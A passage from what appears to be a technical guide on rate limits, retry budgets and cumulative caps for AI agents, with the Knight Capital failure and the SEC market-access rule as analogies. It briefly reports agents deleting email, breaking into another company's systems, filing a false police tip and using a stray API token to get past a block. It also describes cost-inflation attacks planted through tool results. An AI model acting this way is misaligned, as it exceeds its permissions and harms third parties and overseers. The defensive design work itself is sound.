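A limiter that works correctly can still cause simultaneous calls. Suppose agents make 200 email calls at once under a fixed window of 60 a minute. The limiter admits 60 and refuses the other 140 with an instruction to retry in the next minute. If all 140 retry at the reset, it admits 60 and refuses 80, and so on. Sending all 200 emails this way takes 440 attempts. Microsoft's *Rate Limiting pattern* warns that resending refused operations adds traffic and can take several passes.

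The 140 returning calls are a severe test of the limiter because they all arrive together, just as the full allowance becomes available. A limiter that reads the allowance first and deducts from it later might admit them all.

Random delays spread the calls out. OpenAI advises customers to treat the waiting time in a refusal as a minimum and add a small random amount. If the 140 calls come back at random over 30 seconds, an average of fewer than five arrive each second. When the refusal gives no waiting time, OpenAI also recommends *exponential backoff*, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt. Neither method reduces the number of emails that eventually go out.

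*HiveMind* describes a proxy that reads the remaining allowance from each of the provider's responses and, to avoid refusals, pauses agents when the allowance runs low. The proxy also keeps its own count, because many agents may start before the first response arrives and some providers don't report the allowance.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If an email tool, the program that runs it and the agent each make up to four attempts, one email can lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls. Uber's *Better Load Balancing* reports that a single badly configured caller can cause retry storms that multiply traffic 10 to 100 times. OpenAI recommends turning off the retries in its software library if the customer's program has its own, and limiting the number of attempts and the total time. Its sample programs in several languages stop after six attempts. These settings don't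 control the agent itself, which may read an error message and decide to start again.

A *retry budget* limits the total number of retries across all calls. If the 200 email calls share a budget of 20 retries, the agents make at most 220 attempts, compared with up to 12,800 under the three retry layers. The budget can also reduce harm, because fewer emails go out. The limiter admits 60 emails in the first minute and the 20 retries in the next, so the other 120 emails are never sent unless an agent submits them as new calls. The retry budget needs the same one-step check as any other limit, since many calls may fail and try to use it at the same moment.

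Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's catalogue, with 27 of the 110 entries. The number is approximate, because two people sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately on the groupings.

Retries can also repeat an action that has already succeeded. If an email goes out but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may send it again. OpenAI's billing system gives each event a permanent identifier, so that processing it twice doesn't charge the customer twice. An email service could recognise repeated messages the same way, but only if the retry carries the original identifier. If the agent writes the message again from scratch, the service will treat it as new.

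## How much harm can be done before someone stops the agent?

If every action passes through one limiter and none can do more than h units of harm, the harm an agent can do within the stop time, T, is at most

h × E(T).

For a token bucket that holds b credits and gains r a minute, this is h(b + rT), with T in minutes. If there is also a cumulative cap C, the limiter refuses everything after the first C calls, and the harm is at most

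h × min(C, b + rT).

Suppose an email agent's bucket holds 10 credits and gains one a minute, and the agent's cap is 200 emails. If stopping it takes ten minutes, it can send at most 20 wrong emails. If each costs no more than $50 to put right, the total cost is at most $1,000.

The formulas assume that no requests go out after the stop, so whoever stops the agent also has to discard any queued requests. Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, so T doesn't end until the last sub-agent has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a parent agent pass a shutdown on to its sub-agents, and that every agent shut down by itself after a time limit.

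### What takes up the stop time

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale AI risks, describes four steps in stopping an agent: detect, understand, decide and intervene. Switching the agent off is usually the quickest part. The steps take time even when someone is already watching. Yue's OpenClaw agent was still deleting her email three minutes after she first asked it what it was doing.

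An operator can also pause an agent before investigating what it did. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If detection takes four minutes, understanding and deciding take five, and the switch takes one, pausing first cuts T from ten minutes to five, and the maximum in the example falls from 20 emails to 15.

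A limiter could also pause the agent automatically at the first refusal. An agent that sends as fast as it can would then get ten emails out before the limiter paused it at the eleventh. This is useful against loops, but a legitimate batch of eleven would also trigger the pause. An agent that sends one email a minute would never trigger it, so the worst case stays the same.

T should be the longest it might take someone to stop the agent, including on nights and weekends. If nobody is on duty for 14 hours, the example bucket lets the agent send 850 emails. The operator could turn off the refill when the last supervisor goes home, which would leave the agent at most ten credits for the night.

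### Choosing the burst and the refill rate

An operator who can tolerate 20 wrong emails and needs ten minutes to stop the agent must keep b + 10r at or below 20. A bucket that holds 10 credits and gains one a minute (b = 10, r = 1) meets this condition. But a legitimate mailing to 200 people then takes 190 minutes, because ten emails go out at once and the other 190 follow at one a minute.

The table compares this bucket with three others and with a sliding-window log, all of which allow 20 emails in ten minutes.

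| Limiter | Most emails if stopping takes 30 minutes | Time to send 10 honest emails | Time to send 200 honest emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 15, r = 0.5 a minute | 30 | At once | 370 minutes |
| b = 10, r = 1 a minute | 40 | At once | 190 minutes |
| b = 5, r = 1.5 a minute | 50 | Just over 3 minutes | 130 minutes |
| b = 1, r = 1.9 a minute | 58 | Just under 5 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Sliding-window log, 20 in ten minutes | 60 | At once | 90 minutes |

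A larger bucket with a slower refill is safer if the operator has underestimated T, the time it takes to stop the agent. The sliding-window log lets legitimate work finish fastest but allows the most requests if the stop comes late. An operator who has never timed a stop should probably choose one of the first two.

The mailing takes at least 90 minutes under any limiter that allows only 20 emails in any ten minutes, because nine ten-minute periods allow only 180 emails. To go faster, the operator has to shorten T, accept more wrong emails or treat some emails differently. If the operator could stop the agent in two minutes, a log that allowed 20 emails every two minutes would let the agent finish the mailing in 18 minutes.

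### Making room for honest work

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its task. Separate limits for different types of action can help, because most tasks need a large allowance for only a few types.

Suppose a wrong email to a colleague does a tenth of the harm of one to a customer. The operator could use one bucket for customers, with 5 credits and a refill of one every two minutes, and another for colleagues, with 50 credits and a refill of five a minute. In ten minutes the agent can send at most 10 emails to customers and 100 to colleagues. If all of them are wrong, they do as much harm as 20 wrong emails to customers. A newsletter to 200 colleagues takes 30 minutes, but a mailing to 200 customers takes six and a half hours, so this division suits an agent that writes mostly to colleagues. The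 limiter has to use the address to tell customers from colleagues, since a faulty agent might label its emails wrongly.

A person can approve a larger allowance for the occasional large mailing to customers. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a similar rule for financial agents, in which they act alone on anything below a set value and a person decides on anything above it. The paper warns that this ceiling alone doesn't limit the total.

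The approval should cover one text and one list of recipients, and should expire. If it just added 200 credits to the bucket, an agent that went wrong afterwards could use them for anything. Even a narrow approval raises the maximum harm. If the approver overlooks a mistake in the text, 200 people get the wrong email, and the agent can still send 20 other emails before someone stops it.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that an agent close to the end of its budget should simplify its work or negotiate for more, instead of failing abruptly. This is sensible when the agent is working properly, but a faulty agent can also ask for more, and a supervisor who gets 50 requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Limiting the number and size of requests would help. With three requests a day, each for at most 200 emails, mistaken approvals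 could add no more than 600 emails a day.

### Slow harm

One email a minute is 1,440 a day, and the example bucket allows them all. No setting of b prevents this, and lowering r only slows it down. At one email an hour, the agent would still send 24 a day until someone noticed.

It can take a long time for anyone to notice what an agent has done. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days later, though Anthropic may have found the tip earlier. An agent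 that sent one email a minute would send more than 116,000 in that time.

Often nobody stops the system. Perez studied 1,213 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI, using two language models to classify each one and fixed rules to resolve their disagreements. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm. In 340 of these, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. Among the 120 incidents involving autonomous systems, 32% ended with a stop. These percentages don't carry over directly to email agents, because two thirds of the autonomous systems did physical harm and the database probably misses many cases in which someone stopped a system before it did any harm. But they are a good reason not to assume that someone will respond quickly to every fault.

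If T has no limit, neither does b + rT, and only the cumulative cap C still bounds the harm. In the example, the agent reaches a cap of 200 after 190 minutes and then can't send anything more, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

A cap that resets automatically is much weaker. With a cap of 200 a day, an agent could send 16,200 emails over 81 full days. If harm can go unnoticed for longer than a day, a person should have to reset the cap. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires this kind of control for automated trading. Investment firms must count how many times a trading strategy has run, and after a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

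The reset only helps if that person checks the work first. Suppose 10 of the 200 emails are wrong and the supervisor reads ten at random. The chance of finding at least one wrong email is about 41%. At that error rate, the agent will send about 25 wrong emails on average before the supervisor finds one. An agent that gets every email wrong fails the first check, so it stops at 200.

C should therefore depend on how much unchecked work the operator can accept. If the agent sends 100 emails on a normal day, a cap of 200 means a check every two days. An operator who can't tolerate more than 20 wrong emails would need a cap of 20 and a thorough check five times a day. It may then be simpler to have someone approve each email.

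### Caps on a single task

The system Chen, Lyu and colleagues built for *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) limits each run of a task to a total of 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, and to 2,100 seconds (35 minutes). It also caps the run's model tokens, at a level that varies with the type of task.

The system defends against attackers who want to run up an agent's costs. In the threat model, an attacker can change what the agent reads, such as documents, tool results and error messages, but can't alter the limits or bypass the program that enforces them. Chen and colleagues tested three attacks. One adds long, useless text that the agent resends with each model call. Another returns an enormous tool result, and the third reports false timeouts so that the agent keeps retrying.

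The defence works as follows:

1. Before the run, a trusted program called the host divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can't add any.
2. When a subtask becomes available, the host gives it a token budget based on normal runs of similar tasks. It does this only once, so retrying or renaming a subtask doesn't bring a new budget.
3. Before each model call, the host makes a reservation for the most tokens the call could use.
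4. The host unlocks the next subtask only after checking the result in the business's own records, such as an order database. The agent's word isn't enough.
5. If a subtask runs out of budget or gets stuck, the host may let it continue from a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the run's tokens. All subtasks share the pool and a total of three recovery attempts.

Every token comes out of a reservation, so the run can't exceed its cap as long as the model provider enforces the maximum response length and reports usage correctly.

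The test used 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. Chen and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had the same subtasks but no token budgets or recovery pool. Without an attack, agents running on the model Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks under both systems and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each attack.

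| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with it | Effect of the defence on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the agent keeps resending | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 percentage points fewer |
| Enormous tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points fewer |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points more |

The defence made a large difference only against the enormous tool result. It saved 5% against false timeouts. The recovery pool mattered more for getting work done. Under attack, the defended agents completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with the pool and between 21% and 31% without it, so a hard budget with no second chance would have stopped most of the legitimate work.

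These budgets limit the cost of model tokens, not the harm an agent does. A tool call that sends an email uses no tokens itself, so the agent could send 400 wrong emails in one run. In the same 35 minutes, the bucket that starts with 10 credits and gains one a minute would allow 45. The caps also apply to each run separately, so the agent could send 4,000 over ten runs. An operator could still use a budget that no retry or restart can renew, but should set one for each tool that can do harm and count its calls across all runs.

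### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, cost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, describes what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first enforcement action under the SEC's market-access rule (SEC, 2013).

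Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installed a new version on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A setting that activated a new feature on the seven updated servers activated this old code on the eighth.

The old code originally counted the shares bought or sold for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete, so the count acted as a cumulative cap. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

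Over about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones. This resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second, or almost 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the trading software and the error. The market didn't open until 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

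After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected this limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff had to watch the monitoring tool themselves because it gave no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions had grown evenly to their final $6.65 billion, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic check before each order could have enforced the limit, but a person watching a screen couldn't have reacted in time.

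Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the cause while the software kept trading. They removed the new version from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Looking for the cause before stopping the software lengthened T, and removing the new version increased the rate of harm.

### What the market-access rule requires

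The SEC adopted its market-access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure. A broker with direct access to an exchange must set total credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for itself, and reject any order that would exceed them. Where appropriate, it must also set finer limits, such as one for a single stock. It must reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, or that seem to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

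The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains some of the details. A broker can't let an excessive order through and then try to cancel it quickly, because the order might be executed first. A broker that trades on several exchanges can give each a share of the total limit, as an operator can divide a limit among sub-agents. After a limit has blocked orders, the broker may raise it if circumstances justify it, but should record the reasons. All of these rules would make sense for an agent that sends email.

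The comparison with agents is imperfect in two ways. Knight's faulty software did only one kind of thing, through one system, whereas an AI agent can look for another route when something blocks it, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a stray API token. Share orders also have a price and a size, so a broker can add up very different trades in dollars, but there is no comparable unit for adding up a deleted file and an email to the wrong customer.

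A broker can often sell shares it bought by mistake, possibly at a loss, and the sale reduces its exposure. A limit on position size can therefore allow new trades once old ones are closed. A cap on harmful emails shouldn't work this way, because sending a correct email doesn't cancel out a wrong one.

The law is different too. All orders to a US stock exchange must go through a broker that the rule covers, while an agent can act through thousands of services that have no common regulator. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments on AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven.

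### Testing the limits

The rule didn't prevent Knight's failure, partly because nobody had asked what would happen if the trading software malfunctioned. Knight's compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed they worked as intended and concluded that the company met the rule. An operator should instead try to get past its own limits. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes spending limits for agents, suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces the limit. The paper's own software had a defect that this question would have revealed, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct.

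The following tests assume a shared bucket that holds 10 credits and gains one a minute, and a cap of 200 emails that only a person can reset. The operator should send the emails to its own test addresses and start each test with the bucket full and no emails counted toward the cap.

1. Time the calls to a window boundary. Send ten emails just before the minute changes and ten just after. Only ten should go out. If all 20 do, the limiter is probably using a fixed window.
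2. Send 100 emails in parallel. Again, only ten should go out. Repeat this many times, because the fault may appear only when two calls arrive within the same millisecond.
3. Spread the calls over several keys. Send ten emails at once from each of five keys, then do the same with five sub-agents. Each time, ten should go out in total. If 50 do, each key or sub-agent has its own bucket.
4. Send a slow drip of one email a minute without telling the supervisors. The limiter should refuse the 201st, a little over three hours later, and every one after that, including the next day. If a supervisor notices earlier, record how long it took, since this gives a realistic figure for the detection part of T.
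5. Disconnect the counter store after 150 emails and keep trying to send. Nothing should go out beyond any emergency allowance. Then reconnect it and continue at one a minute. The limiter should admit only the 50 emails left under the cap, less any that went out during the outage.
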